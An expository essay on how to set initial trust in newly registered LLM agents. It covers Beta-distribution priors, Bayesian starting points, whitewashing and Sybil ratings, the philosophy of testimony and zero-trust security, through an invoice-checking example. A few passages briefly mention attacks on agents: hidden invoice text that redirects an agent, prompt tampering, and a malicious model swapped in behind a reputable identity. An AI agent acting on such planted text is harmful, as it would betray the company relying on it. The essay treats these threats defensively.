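# Initial trust in newly provisioned LLM agents with unknown histories

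## What it means to trust an agent with no record

Initial trust is one party's estimate, before any dealings with another, of how likely the other is to do a given job as expected. People make these estimates when they hire a stranger or lend to a new customer. Computer scientists took up the problem in the 1990s, when they began to design autonomous programs, called agents, that choose their own partners. It has since become a practical problem for agents built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chat assistants. An LLM agent can read documents, operate other software and pass work to other agents. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, describes open networks in which agents created by different organisations find, hire and pay one another with no earlier relationship.

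A newly provisioned agent is one that somebody has just created, configured or registered, and that has no record of dealings with the party deciding whether to rely on it. That party is the trustor and the agent is the trustee.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders and pays for supplies. Invoices come in faster than the staff can check them, so the purchasing agent looks for another agent to compare each invoice with the order and the delivery note. A registry lists a candidate, N, which joined yesterday. Its entry contains only an identifier, a web address and a line stating that N checks invoices. Neither the purchasing agent nor anyone it can ask has dealt with N, but it must decide whether to give N the work.

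### What N consists of

N is built around a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. N's makers may have fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on narrower material such as accounting documents. N also has a system prompt (standing instructions that set the model's role), tools such as access to a ledger, and some store of memory. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines an LLM agent similarly, as model parameters plus a prompt that sets up the agent, with memory logs and tool outputs added to the input at each call where needed. N's operator is the person or firm that runs it and collects its fees.

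The word "agent" is often used for any of four things that *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates: the model, the configured agent, the running instance, and the authority that a person or firm has delegated. One configuration can run as thousands of instances at once. *AI Identity* places most identity-related weaknesses in the configured agent, because an attacker can slip text into the prompt, steal credentials or misuse tools without changing the weights. A published test of N's underlying model therefore gives the purchasing agent some evidence about the weights, but none about the prompt that N's operator wrote last week.

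Provisioning N means choosing a model, perhaps fine-tuning it, writing the prompt, connecting the tools, deciding what N will remember between jobs, and obtaining credentials. Several firms may share this work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns separate duties to the model developer, who should supply verifiable facts about the model's origin, the agent developer, who builds the means of issuing credentials, and the deployer, who manages those credentials while the agent is in use.

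Registering an agent can require very little information about it. ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on public blockchains, went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. An owner who registers an agent receives a numbered token and can link to a file describing the agent or leave the link blank. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, and counted more than 170,000 agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that pointed to at least one live service. On Ethereum, batch transactions created nearly half of all registered agents, with 182 in the largest batch. Being on a register is therefore very weak evidence that an agent works, let alone that it works well. More generally, *Governable Individuals* (2026) argues that an identifier persists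 through any change in the system it names because it certifies nothing about that system.

### Trust as a probability

Initial trust in N can be written as a number p, the trustor's probability that N will do a particular task as expected. *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations through Stereotypes* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2010) uses a working definition of this kind to evaluate unknown partners from experience with known ones. The value of p depends on the task, so it might be 0.97 for adding up line items and 0.6 for noticing that a supplier's bank details are forged. It also depends on the trustor, since two companies with different evidence can reasonably hold different values of p for the same agent. Each value also carries a weight that reflects the evidence behind it. A guess of 0.8 should change much faster as outcomes arrive than an estimate of 0.8 drawn from a thousand similar agents.

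Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argued in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that trust is a structure of beliefs about the trustee, above all about its competence and willingness, and that a single probability hides what the trustor most needs to know. Suppose the purchasing agent puts its trust in N at 0.8. N might misread about one scanned invoice in five, or it might read perfectly while its operator has a side arrangement with certain suppliers who send a fifth of the invoices. Cleaner scans would fix the misreading but not the side arrangement, for which the company would need a second check on those suppliers or a different agent.

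Their own model still produces a single probability. It multiplies the trustor's degrees of belief that the trustee has the opportunity to do the task, is able to do it, and will actually do it, assuming that these are independent. (That assumption seems doubtful for an LLM agent, since a line of text hidden in an invoice could both spoil N's reading and redirect its actions.) They also accept that the trustor bases its decision on the resulting probability. Their objection is therefore to leaving p unexplained, not to using p in a decision. It also suggests caution with newcomers, because evidence of ability, such as a test score, may be weak evidence of willingness.

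### The decision to rely

Whether to rely on an agent depends on both the delegator's estimate of its capability and the threshold that estimate must meet, which varies with what is at stake. A delegator may therefore decline to rely on an agent despite a high estimate, or rely on one despite a low estimate. The field's vocabulary blurs the distinction between estimate and threshold. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines trust as a delegator's degree of belief in another agent's capability to carry out a task within the stated constraints and the implied intent. In the next paragraph, it describes trust as the private threshold that the delegator sets.

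The standard way to find it comes from sociology. Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay of 1981–82, treated placing trust as a bet. Let G be what the trustor gains if the trustee performs and L what it loses if the trustee fails, both measured against not relying at all. Relying on N then has an expected value of

pG − (1 − p)L.

This is positive when pG exceeds (1 − p)L, or, in Coleman's form, when p/(1 − p) exceeds L/G. Solving for p gives the rule: rely if

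p > L/(G + L).

Suppose a correct check by N leaves the company 10 euros better off than checking by hand, and a wrong one leaves it 90 euros worse off. Then p must exceed 90/(10 + 90), or 0.9. If the company sends N only invoices on which it can lose at most 10 euros, the threshold drops to 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. If the purchasing agent rates N at 0.8, that is below the first threshold but well above the second, although neither N nor the evidence about it has changed. Tomašev and colleagues recommend capping transaction value and requiring oversight for agents that have earned little trust. Such measures also cost money. If enforcing the cap costs 2 euros in supervision per invoice, whatever the result, the gain G falls to 8, the loss L rises to 12, and the threshold becomes 0.6.

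Coleman's rule assumes a risk-neutral trustor. Castelfranchi and Falcone doubted that this is enough even for well-designed artificial decision makers, and added a limit on acceptable damage. Above that limit, the trustor refuses no matter how small the chance of failure or how large the potential gain. A company might well set such a limit for payments that could bankrupt it.

The rule also compares N only with using no agent, though there may be better options. Tomašev and colleagues list four options for an agent with a task: do it alone, pass it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, pass it to an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. Suppose the purchasing agent rates an established checker at 0.97, and the original terms of 10 and 90 euros apply. Each invoice sent to that checker has an expected value of 9.7 − 2.7 = 7 euros, compared with 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 euros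 for N at 0.95. Although N is above the threshold of 0.9, the established checker is the better choice unless N's fee is more than 2 euros lower.

Of the three quantities, p is often the hardest to estimate. Coleman's leading example is a London merchant bank that arranged a payment of £200,000 to an Amsterdam shipyard within minutes of a telephone call from a Norwegian shipowner. The banker knew the possible loss exactly and the possible gain, future business, only roughly, but the main unknown was whether the shipowner would repay. Such bankers depend on information about their clients, and Coleman thought a trustor seeks information to move its estimate well above or below the threshold. The distance between the estimate and the threshold is therefore a rough guide to how much effort the purchasing agent should put into investigating N. One good piece of evidence could reverse the decision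 if the estimate is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.9, but only very bad news could reverse it if the loss is capped and the threshold is 0.5.

### Why a record may be empty

N's blank profile is compatible with several different pasts, and they call for different estimates.

N may have no history because its operator finished the prompt yesterday and it has not yet processed an invoice. Even so, an LLM agent is seldom completely unknown. If N is a new instance of a widely used model, many other instances of that model have already been at work, some of them on invoices. Otsuka and colleagues treat two deployments of the same weights as having the same identity at the level of the model, while noting that the two may behave differently in context. Evidence about the model's other instances is therefore relevant to N, though changes made by N's operator make it less reliable.

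The trustor has to know what kind of agent it is dealing with, and often it has only the operator's claim to rely on. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) considers coding agents that rely on a remote service, where the customer sees the advertised name of a model but cannot inspect the weights or the provider's logs. It proposes collecting samples of how each known model behaves inside a fixed set of surrounding software, then comparing the service with those samples. A match supports the advertised name but does not prove it. The method can also return "unknown", in which case the trustor has no known kind of agent to reason from.

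N may instead have a history that the purchasing agent cannot see. It may have checked invoices for two years on another marketplace, or under a private contract whose results the client does not share. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of trust and reputation systems, because the data stay behind when an agent moves between applications and it has to rebuild its reputation from nothing. In the paper's design, each agent carries its record with it and judges for itself whether it can do a job. This works if agents are honest and willing, as the paper assumes, but a company seems unlikely to assume that about N. The purchasing agent may also be unable to see the history of other agents run by N's operator. Under the payment scheme in *AgentValve* (2026), one client may register several agents,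 each with its own identifier and independent trust profile. N's operator could have run a dozen other invoice checkers, good or bad, and N's profile would not show it.

The worst possibility is that N's operator discarded a bad record. An earlier agent with the same weights, prompt and tools may have approved a run of inflated invoices, and the operator may have registered the same system again as N after its ratings collapsed. This practice is known as whitewashing. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that where anyone may register, an operator can abandon an agent and replace it at relatively low cost, with limited consequences for itself. N's profile doesn't show whether this happened, so a trustor with no further evidence has to account for both possibilities in its estimate.

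A full record can mislead in a similar way. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an operator who builds a high reputation under a valid identity and then secretly swaps the underlying model for a malicious one. The identity's record then no longer helps predict the agent's behavior. An honest upgrade to a new model raises a milder form of the same problem, so the *Singapore Consensus* asks deployers to have agents attested again whenever the agent or its model changes. At the other extreme, *Synergy* (2026) observes that an agent with no lasting identity starts every interaction from zero, so it could do good work for years and still be a newcomer.

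### Newcomers and cold starts

The purchasing agent does not know N, but it has paid some other agents for work, its colleagues have used others, and it can ask how agents like N have turned out. This is the newcomer case, with one unknown agent among known ones. In a cold start, such as the first day of a new marketplace, nobody knows anybody, so there are no past partners to compare N with and no experienced buyers to consult. Writers often use "cold start" for both. Lygizou and Kalles do so, though their model treats the two cases differently. In it, an agent facing a new customer starts from the average of its results on that task with earlier customers, and uses a preset value only when it has no such results.

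Ethereum's ERC-8004 register came close to a true cold start on its opening day, when more than 13,000 agents were registered and no client had yet used it to rate any of them. Even then, a buyer who could find out which models the agents ran on would have had some basis for judging them. A complete cold start is probably rare among LLM agents because so many of them share a few underlying models. Most of what can be done for N depends on other agents having come before it.

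The purchasing agent can draw on evidence that varies in how closely it reflects N's own conduct. Direct evidence is the outcomes of the company's own dealings with N, and at the start there is none. Indirect evidence is everything else that bears on how N will behave: witness reports (other parties' accounts of their dealings with N), N's features and origin, its test results, and what its operator stands to lose if N fails.

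Ratings on a register look like witness reports but may be worthless. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as apparent Sybils, which are multiple identities that one party runs to distort the scores. After they removed feedback from those accounts, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base had no valid feedback left. A careful buyer would therefore see most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base as being in the same position as N.

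## Why setting initial trust differs from updating it

A computational trust model mostly calculates scores from outcomes, and N has none. Its first score is instead a value that someone supplied in advance, which is one reason to treat setting initial trust as a separate problem from updating it.

### Base rate and prior strength

Many trust models use the Beta distribution, a curve over all the success rates that an agent might have, from 0 to 1. The curve narrows as outcomes accumulate, and its mean serves as the estimate p. Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, gives the version that belongs to subjective logic, a calculus for opinions that carry an explicit amount of uncertainty. If r is the number of good outcomes and s the number of bad ones,

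expected trust = (r + W·a)/(r + s + W).

Here a is the base rate, the probability of good conduct before any evidence about the individual. W is the prior strength, the number of observations the base rate counts as. In Jøsang's example, two good outcomes and one bad, with a base rate of 0.9 and W = 2, give (2 + 1.8)/5 = 0.76.

The same opinion can be split into belief (r/(r + s + W)), disbelief (s/(r + s + W)) and uncertainty (W/(r + s + W)), which add up to 1. Expected trust is belief plus uncertainty multiplied by the base rate a, so the base rate stands in for missing evidence. For N, r and s are both 0, so uncertainty is 1 and expected trust is a, the value that was put into the formula.

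Now suppose N checks one invoice and gets it wrong. What the purchasing agent should think next depends on both starting numbers:

| Base rate a | Prior strength W | Trust before any outcome | Trust after one failure | Straight successes needed from the start to pass 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9 |

Two trustors who both start at 0.8 would make the same decision about N's first invoice but could easily disagree about the second. If the loss is capped so that the threshold is 0.5, a trustor with W = 2 gives up on N after two consecutive failures, when its estimate falls to 0.40. A trustor with W = 20 gives up after twelve. Initial trust therefore consists of two numbers, a and W, and a model that specifies only a omits how slowly the estimate will change with new evidence.

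Jøsang normally sets W to 2. With a base rate of 0.5, this makes the starting curve flat, so every success rate is equally likely. He warns that a larger W would make the model insensitive to new observations. That is good advice for a trustor who knows nothing about agents of N's kind but bad advice for one who knows a lot, because a single failure should then count for little. Burnett and colleagues also fix W at 2, even though their base rate comes from experience with similar agents. As a result, a guess of 0.8 and a well-supported class estimate of 0.8 both fall to 0.53 after one failure.

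The trustor can estimate W as well as a from the records of known agents. The variance of a Beta distribution is a(1 − a)/(W + 1). If known invoice checkers have success rates that average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is 0.01 and W is 15. If the standard deviation is 0.2, W is only 3. Having more known checkers lets the trustor estimate their average more precisely, but the spread among them determines how well that average predicts N's success rate. A thousand checkers of widely varying quality would therefore give a very reliable base rate but a small W.

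The base rate of a trust prior is easy to confuse with its weight, W. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a system that estimates how far to trust each sensor-carrying agent in a smart city. The system sets initial trust in a separate "Step 0" before any updating. The paper suggests high-variance priors for new agents (a small W, in Beta terms) to limit their influence until a reliable estimate forms. But the system weights an agent's data by the mean trust in that agent. A small W lets that mean change quickly once evidence comes in, but only a lower base rate would reduce the agent's influence at the start.

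Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can We Trust Subjective Logic for Information Fusion?*, report serious problems with the foundations of subjective logic, including the link between opinions and Beta distributions. But the formula for expected trust doesn't depend on the rest of the calculus, since it is just the mean of a Beta distribution after r successes and s failures.

The argument that setting initial trust is a different problem from updating it has four premises:

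1. Bayes' rule constrains how a probability changes, not where it starts.
2. Indirect evidence concerns other agents, so a trustor who uses it must assume that their conduct carries over to the newcomer.
3. The starting value decides whether direct evidence ever arrives, since nobody observes an agent that nobody tries.
4. The starting value affects which agents turn up, because it is what an operator gets back by discarding a bad identity.

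### What Bayes' rule leaves open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two rules that most Bayesians accept. The first is that probabilities must be coherent. For example, the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities must add up to 1. The second is that people who learn something should update by conditionalization, setting the probabilities of the possibilities it excludes to zero and scaling up the rest by a common factor. The problem of the priors is the question of what else, if anything, should govern the probabilities that people start with.

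The two rules leave more undecided than they seem to. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has seen a hundred ravens, all black. The rules do not determine whether that person should become more or less confident that the next raven will be black.

The same can happen with N. Suppose the purchasing agent gives probability 0.5 to N being an honest checker that gets 99% of invoices right, and 0.5 to N being a fraud that will check a hundred invoices perfectly and then pass a forged one. At first, its probability that the 101st check will be right is 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.50. A hundred correct checks are certain if N is a fraud, but have a probability of only 0.37 if N is honest. After seeing them, the purchasing agent's probability that the next check will be right falls to about 0.27. The purchasing agent has followed Bayes' rule throughout, and it trusts N less because of N's perfect record.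 The Beta model can't produce this result because it assumes a constant success rate, which is a substantial assumption about N.

Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting point. Some compare Bayesian reasoning to deductive logic, which requires premises to be consistent but doesn't supply them. Objective Bayesians want a rule beyond Bayes' rule to keep bias out of the starting point. On either view, Bayes' rule alone doesn't determine where to start.

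The purchasing agent also had no opinion about N until yesterday, and conditionalization, on its most natural reading, covers changes of opinion but not the formation of new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a physics student who first hears of general relativity and forms an initial opinion of it. One proposed extension of conditionalization requires people to preserve the ratios between the possibilities they already had in mind. Suppose the purchasing agent is considering which of its candidates is the best checker, and rates two established ones at 1:2. When N appears, the ratios become 1:2:x. The extended rule keeps the 1:2 but doesn't determine x, the weight given to N.

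### Starting from ignorance

The best-known proposal for filling the gap is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them over the others. The probabilities it assigns depend on how the possibilities are divided. If N's check of an invoice is counted as either right or wrong, its base rate is 0.5. If wrong checks are split into missed errors and false alarms, there are three possibilities, and N's chance of being right drops to one in three.

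Philosophers usually make the point with a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres. If equal intervals of length are equally likely, the probability that the side is under 2 centimetres is 1/3. But a square with a side under 2 centimetres has an area under 4 square centimetres, and the possible areas range from 1 to 16. If equal intervals of area are equally likely, the probability is 3/15, or 1/5.

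For N the discrepancy can be far larger. Suppose every invoice has ten lines, N reads each line correctly with the same unknown probability q, independently of the others, and its check is right only if it reads all ten correctly. Given the same information about N, a trustor who treats all success rates per invoice as equally likely expects N to be right half the time, while one who treats all values of q as equally likely expects it to be right about 9% of the time, because the average of q¹⁰ is 1/11.

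The philosopher Roger White defended the principle against this objection in 2010, arguing that at least one of the two claims of evenly balanced evidence must be mistaken, so the error lies in the principle's inputs. Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes instead looked for starting probabilities that stay the same under a change of units, which gives 1/2 for the square. White's reply seems fair, but it doesn't help the purchasing agent much. To know whether invoices or lines are the right unit, the agent would need evidence about how invoice checkers fail, and that evidence would come from other agents.

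John Maynard Keynes criticized indifference with an example of two urns. One holds five white and five black balls, and the other holds ten balls in an unknown mixture. Indifference gives a probability of 0.5 for drawing white from either, yet people know much more about the first urn. Prior strength captures part of this difference. If somebody draws three white balls in a row, replacing each one, the estimate for the first urn should stay at 0.5, while the estimate for the second should rise.

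Some philosophers think that representing a belief by a single curve still assumes too much knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the alternative, which uses a set of probability functions, each updated separately by Bayes' rule. If W = 2 and the set includes every base rate between 0 and 1, the estimates of N run from r/(r + s + 2) to (r + 2)/(r + s + 2). Before any observations, this range is 0 to 1. One failure narrows it to between 0 and 0.67, while eight straight successes would instead have narrowed it to between 0.8 and 1.

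This accurately represents ignorance, but the purchasing agent still has to decide. With a threshold of 0.5, some members of the committee favour using N and others oppose it. Mark Kaplan, whom the encyclopedia quotes, distinguished this indecision from indifference. A one-cent cut in N's fee would lead the purchasing agent to choose N if it were indifferent between N and checking by hand, but might not if it were undecided. A company that relied on an agent only when the whole range lay above the threshold would never send N a first invoice.

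Imprecise starting points can also block learning. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* discusses an objection from White and Aron Vallinder that people who reason this way can remain ambivalent about a hypothesis whatever they observe. In the Beta model, this happens if the committee includes every value of W as well as every base rate. However many invoices N gets right, some member with a low a and an enormous W has hardly moved, so the range stays as wide as ever. The philosopher Seamus Bradley defends imprecise probabilities, arguing that some of them do better than precise ones at combining coherence, learning and indifference to how the problem is presented. In the Beta model, learning resumes if the trustor puts an upper limit on W, but that requires it to choose a prior strength.

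A starting probability of exactly 0 or 1 is worse than one that is merely wrong. Conditionalization scales probabilities up by multiplying them, and any multiple of zero is zero. If the purchasing agent gives zero probability to a side arrangement between N's operator and certain suppliers, it will never suspect one, however many inflated invoices from those suppliers N approves. Jøsang calls an opinion with no uncertainty "dogmatic". A company policy of always accepting agents from its own software vendor is an opinion of this kind. (The formula for expected trust hides the danger. With a = 0 and W = 2 it climbs to 0.8 after eight successes, whereas a Bayesian who was certain that N always fails could not have moved at all.)

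A trustor with little evidence can still work out what its starting numbers imply. The statistician I. J. Good proposed first deciding what one ought to believe after various possible results, then calculating the prior that would lead to those beliefs. Suppose the company's accountants would start N at 0.8 and think one failure should lower it to 0.7. Then 0.8W/(W + 1) = 0.7, so W = 7. This value is only as good as the accountants' judgement, but they may find it easier to judge how they would react to a mistake than to choose W directly.

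### Evidence that comes from other agents

In the Beta model, each of N's own outcomes adds one to r or s. Other agents' outcomes affect the estimate only through a and W, so their conduct carries over imperfectly to N. If known checkers average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, W is 15, and even a million invoices checked between them count for only as much as fifteen of N's own.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayesians hold that a person who knows the chance of an event should adopt it as their degree of belief, provided they know nothing else that bears on whether the event will happen. If 80% of invoice checkers performed well and N were drawn at random from them, the purchasing agent should start at 0.8. But the purchasing agent also knows other things about N, such as that N registered yesterday and has an almost empty profile. The 80% figure applies only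 if those facts don't affect how likely N is to perform well.

The premise is too broad, though. Some indirect evidence is about N itself. For example, if the company tests N on twenty old invoices, the results are N's own. The trustor must then assume that N will behave the same way in real work as in the test, and this assumption could fail for different reasons. Direct evidence needs an assumption too. Fifty correct checks predict the fifty-first only if N's operator hasn't replaced the model and the next invoice resembles the others. The difference is therefore one of degree, and for an LLM agent it may sometimes be small, since another instance with the same weights, prompt and tools could give the purchasing agent more information about N than N's own record from before an upgrade.

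### Whether the starting point wears off

Bayes' rule leaves the starting point open, and that choice matters more the longer trustors with different starting points take to agree. Under the Beta model, their estimates eventually converge. If two trustors share a prior strength W and have base rates that differ by d, their estimates differ by W·d/(n + W) after n shared outcomes. With base rates of 0.8 and 0.5, they need ten outcomes to come within 0.05 of each other if W = 2, and a hundred if W = 20.

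Two companies' estimates may move apart before they converge. Suppose one company has a base rate of 0.8 and W = 20, another has 0.5 and W = 2, and both watch N fail repeatedly. Their estimates start 0.30 apart and are 0.50 apart after four failures, because the second company lowers its estimate much faster. The gap doesn't return to 0.30 until the 28th failure.

More general results, known as merging-of-opinions theorems, show that under certain conditions, two coherent people must each be certain that their opinions will merge as shared evidence accumulates without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the usual worries that the theorems guarantee only that people are certain their opinions will merge, not that they will, and that merging might take too long. It could easily take too long for N, whose operator might rewrite the prompt before the hundredth invoice.

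In some trust models, the initial value never stops affecting an agent's trust. Hallyburton and Pajic offer an option that moves trust part of the way back towards its initial value at every step, on the reasonable ground that old evidence becomes outdated. If each step moves it a tenth of the way back and then adds one new outcome, the model retains the equivalent of ten outcomes in the long run. If N never makes a mistake and W is 20, its trust settles at 26/30, or 0.87, from a base rate of 0.8, and at 20/30, or 0.67, from a base rate of 0.5, leaving a permanent gap of 0.20.

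All of this assumes that outcomes keep arriving, which happens only if somebody uses N, and that depends on the starting value. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, W is 2 and the purchasing agent has no other information about N. If the agent's estimate starts at 0.45, it never sends N an invoice, and the estimate stays at 0.45 whether N's true success rate is 0.3 or 0.95. If the estimate starts at 0.55, the agent keeps using N until failures outnumber successes. If N's true rate is 0.3, this is certain to happen, after 2.5 invoices on average. If the true rate is 0.95, there is only about a 5% chance that it ever happens. Too much initial trust therefore tends to correct itself after some failures, while too little does not.

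This asymmetry is perhaps the best reason for treating the starting value as special, but it has limits. Another company with a higher starting value might try N and report what happened. The purchasing agent's own staff could also run N alongside their manual checks for a week and compare the results without relying on it. Updating can leave agents stuck in the same way, as it does with the 5% of good checkers that drop out after early bad luck. Any estimate below the threshold can cut off the evidence that would correct it. A newcomer's case is worse because the estimate that excludes it may rest on almost no evidence.

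### How the starting value changes who arrives

With a base rate of 0.8 and W = 2, one failure lowers N's trust to 0.53. If N's operator can register the same system under a new name, its trust returns to 0.80. Anyone who can easily get a new identity therefore never has to accept trust below the starting value. Economists have studied this problem in some detail. An agent that has reached 0.9 has no reason to re-register, so the agents that do tend to be those with poor records.

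Bad agents that re-register as newcomers lower the average success rate of newcomers. Suppose that in one month 100 new invoice checkers join a marketplace, 90 with an average success rate of 0.85 and 10 with a rate of 0.30. The average over all 100 is about 0.80. If each of the 10 bad ones fails, leaves and re-registers three times, there are 130 registrations, 40 of them bad, and the average falls to 0.68. A trustor who still gives newcomers an initial trust of 0.8 now overestimates them, partly because that much trust gave the bad agents a reason to return.

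An estimate and a policy are distinct in principle, since the purchasing agent could believe that newcomers succeed 68% of the time and separately decide what work to offer them. The offer attracts the operators, but under the decision rule it follows from the estimate, so the two are hard to separate. Updating also affects conduct, because agents may work harder when good results raise their scores. But an agent has to earn an updated score, whereas anybody who can register gets the initial one.

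People who make offers often know more than those who receive them. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, used this to explain why many people avoid bets with unknown odds, since outside the laboratory someone who proposes a bet may well have an advantage. For the same reason, an unknown agent that offers to check invoices at half the usual fee might deserve a lower starting estimate.

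### If the base rate is itself learned

A statistician could reply that a better model would remove the need for a separate theory of initial trust, because the trustor can set initial trust in N by updating beliefs about the whole class of invoice checkers. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, the trustor treats a and W as unknown quantities and learns them from data. Each checker has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution for the class. The records of known checkers update the trustor's beliefs about that distribution, and initial trust in N is the model's prediction for the next draw. Empirical Bayes is a shortcut that estimates a and W directly from the records and plugs them in, as in the earlier calculation from the spread among known checkers.

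*An efficient and versatile approach to trust and reputation* presents one such model, HABIT, a hierarchical Bayesian model for agents that must choose partners with which they have little or no experience. When good records exist, this approach is clearly better than choosing 0.5 and 2 by hand. It also considerably weakens the claim that Bayes' rule can't help decide where to start, because these models rely mostly on the rule to infer a new agent's initial trust from old records.

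Records of known agents don't fully determine initial trust, because the top level needs a prior of its own. Suppose that prior counts for two observations of the class average, and each known checker with a long record counts for one. If two trustors have top-level priors with means of 0.2 and 0.8, their estimates of the class average still differ by 0.24 after they learn about three checkers, but by only 0.02 after fifty. So the arbitrary part of initial trust shrinks as the number of known agents grows. It is negligible in a large, well-documented market, but in a complete cold start it is all of initial trust.

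Choosing the class is harder because N belongs to several. It is an invoice checker, an agent built on a particular model, and an agent that joined a register this week. Those groups might have average success rates of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.4. More records would make each figure more precise but wouldn't show which one applies to N. A model can also learn the groupings. *Learning Initial Trust among Interacting Agents* establishes trust among strangers using a nonparametric Bayesian approach, in which the data help determine the number of groups. Somebody still has to choose which features the model compares, and if N resembles none of the existing groups, the model falls back on the top-level prior to make its prediction.

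Even with a hierarchical model, the starting value affects which agents are tried and which operators return as newcomers. The model's records come only from agents that somebody was willing to try, and its predictions help determine which agents are tried next. If its estimate for newcomers is high, operators with bad records have more reason to start again under new identities, and the model's records no longer represent the newcomers it is used to assess. A more elaborate model could allow for both effects, but the trustor would still have to decide whom to try and what to offer them, which inference alone doesn't settle.

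Initial trust therefore doesn't need its own mathematics, as the objection holds. But setting it still requires assuming that N belongs with certain known agents, and the purchasing agent can test that assumption against N's own outcomes only after relying on N or finding another way to observe it. The starting value also still affects which agents get a chance and which come back under new names.

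## Whether to presume trust or distrust in a stranger

The purchasing agent has to choose an initial level of trust in N, even if nothing distinguishes N from any other stranger. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether to believe a stranger's word by default. Designers of computational trust models usually start strangers in the middle of the scale, while security engineers try to give them no trust in advance. Organisational researchers have instead asked why people so often trust newcomers from the first day.

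### Believing what strangers say

The philosophical debate is about testimony, which covers anything a person believes because someone else said it. Relying on N mostly means relying on testimony. According to its register entry, N checks invoices, and once N is at work, the purchasing agent will pay a supplier because N reported that the invoice matched the order.

Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), held that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. If people learned to believe others from experience, he argued, small children would believe the least and adults the most, but children believe almost everything until somebody deceives them. On Reid's view, people believe others by default and learn from experience when to withhold belief.

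Later philosophers defended the same presumption on other grounds. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), argued that personal observation alone could not justify trust in testimony, because one person can check only a tiny share of what others have said, and much of that checking relies on books, maps and other people. He also argued that if a community's reports were mostly false, nobody could learn what its words meant. Tyler Burge, in *Content Preservation* (1993), proposed that people are entitled to accept any intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and that rational sources normally lead to truth.

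David Hume had taken the opposite view in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He thought people should believe witnesses only because, and only as far as, they have observed that such reports match the facts. Elizabeth Fricker developed a more modest version in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She asked hearers to have grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular subject, which they get by watching for signs of insincerity or incompetence. She did not ask them to show that testimony in general is reliable, which Coady had argued they couldn't do. Fricker accepted that young children start by simply believing, but she denied that adults may continue to do so.

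Both sides agree that evidence can overturn trust, so their dispute is about what to do without evidence. Burge's principle would let the purchasing agent accept N's claim unless it has a reason not to, while Fricker's would require evidence for the claim first. Neither principle gives a value for p. Even if the purchasing agent is entitled to believe that N checks invoices, it still doesn't know whether N gets 80% or 99% of them right.

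### A middle value, or no credit in advance

Most computational trust models give a stranger a starting value, usually 0.5. Jøsang's default of a base rate of 0.5 with a prior strength of 2 is the standard example. This value amounts to a forecast that the stranger will fail half the time, and the principle of indifference is a weak basis for such a forecast. Its effect also depends on the threshold for acceptance, since a company with a threshold of 0.9 will turn away every newcomer that starts at 0.5, while one with a threshold of 0.4 will accept them all. Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis, one of the first formal models of trust, offered an alternative called basic trust, a general disposition that an agent forms from all its past experience. An agent that others had often let down would start strangers lower.

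Security engineers have gone furthest in refusing to presume trust. In an older style of network security, a firewall separated a company's network from the outside, and machines inside could reach most things without further checks, so an attacker who got in could move around freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2020, sets out the alternative. It grants no implicit trust to a device or account solely because of its network location or owner. For each request, a policy engine considers the requester's identity, the state of its device and the sensitivity of the resource, then decides whether to grant access for that session. Even if N ran on the company's own server, it would have to authenticate itself before it could read an invoice.

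Despite its name, zero trust does not set p at zero. Zero-trust systems routinely grant requests, and a trustor with p at zero would never rely on anybody. Under zero trust, location and ownership are not sufficient grounds for granting a request. The NIST document also allows the policy engine to combine its information into a score and compare it with a threshold for each resource. Such a system still has to give some score to a requester with no history, so zero trust doesn't remove the problem of the starting value. It also controls only access, and the purchasing agent needs more than that, because N could authenticate correctly and open only the files it was allowed to open, yet still misread every invoice in them.

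The document briefly discusses software agents that act on a network without a person. It warns that an attacker might trick such an agent into doing something the attacker isn't authorized to do, and that agents may face weaker authentication than people, such as a single key instead of several checks. Both warnings apply to N, which reads documents written by outsiders.

### Why people often start high

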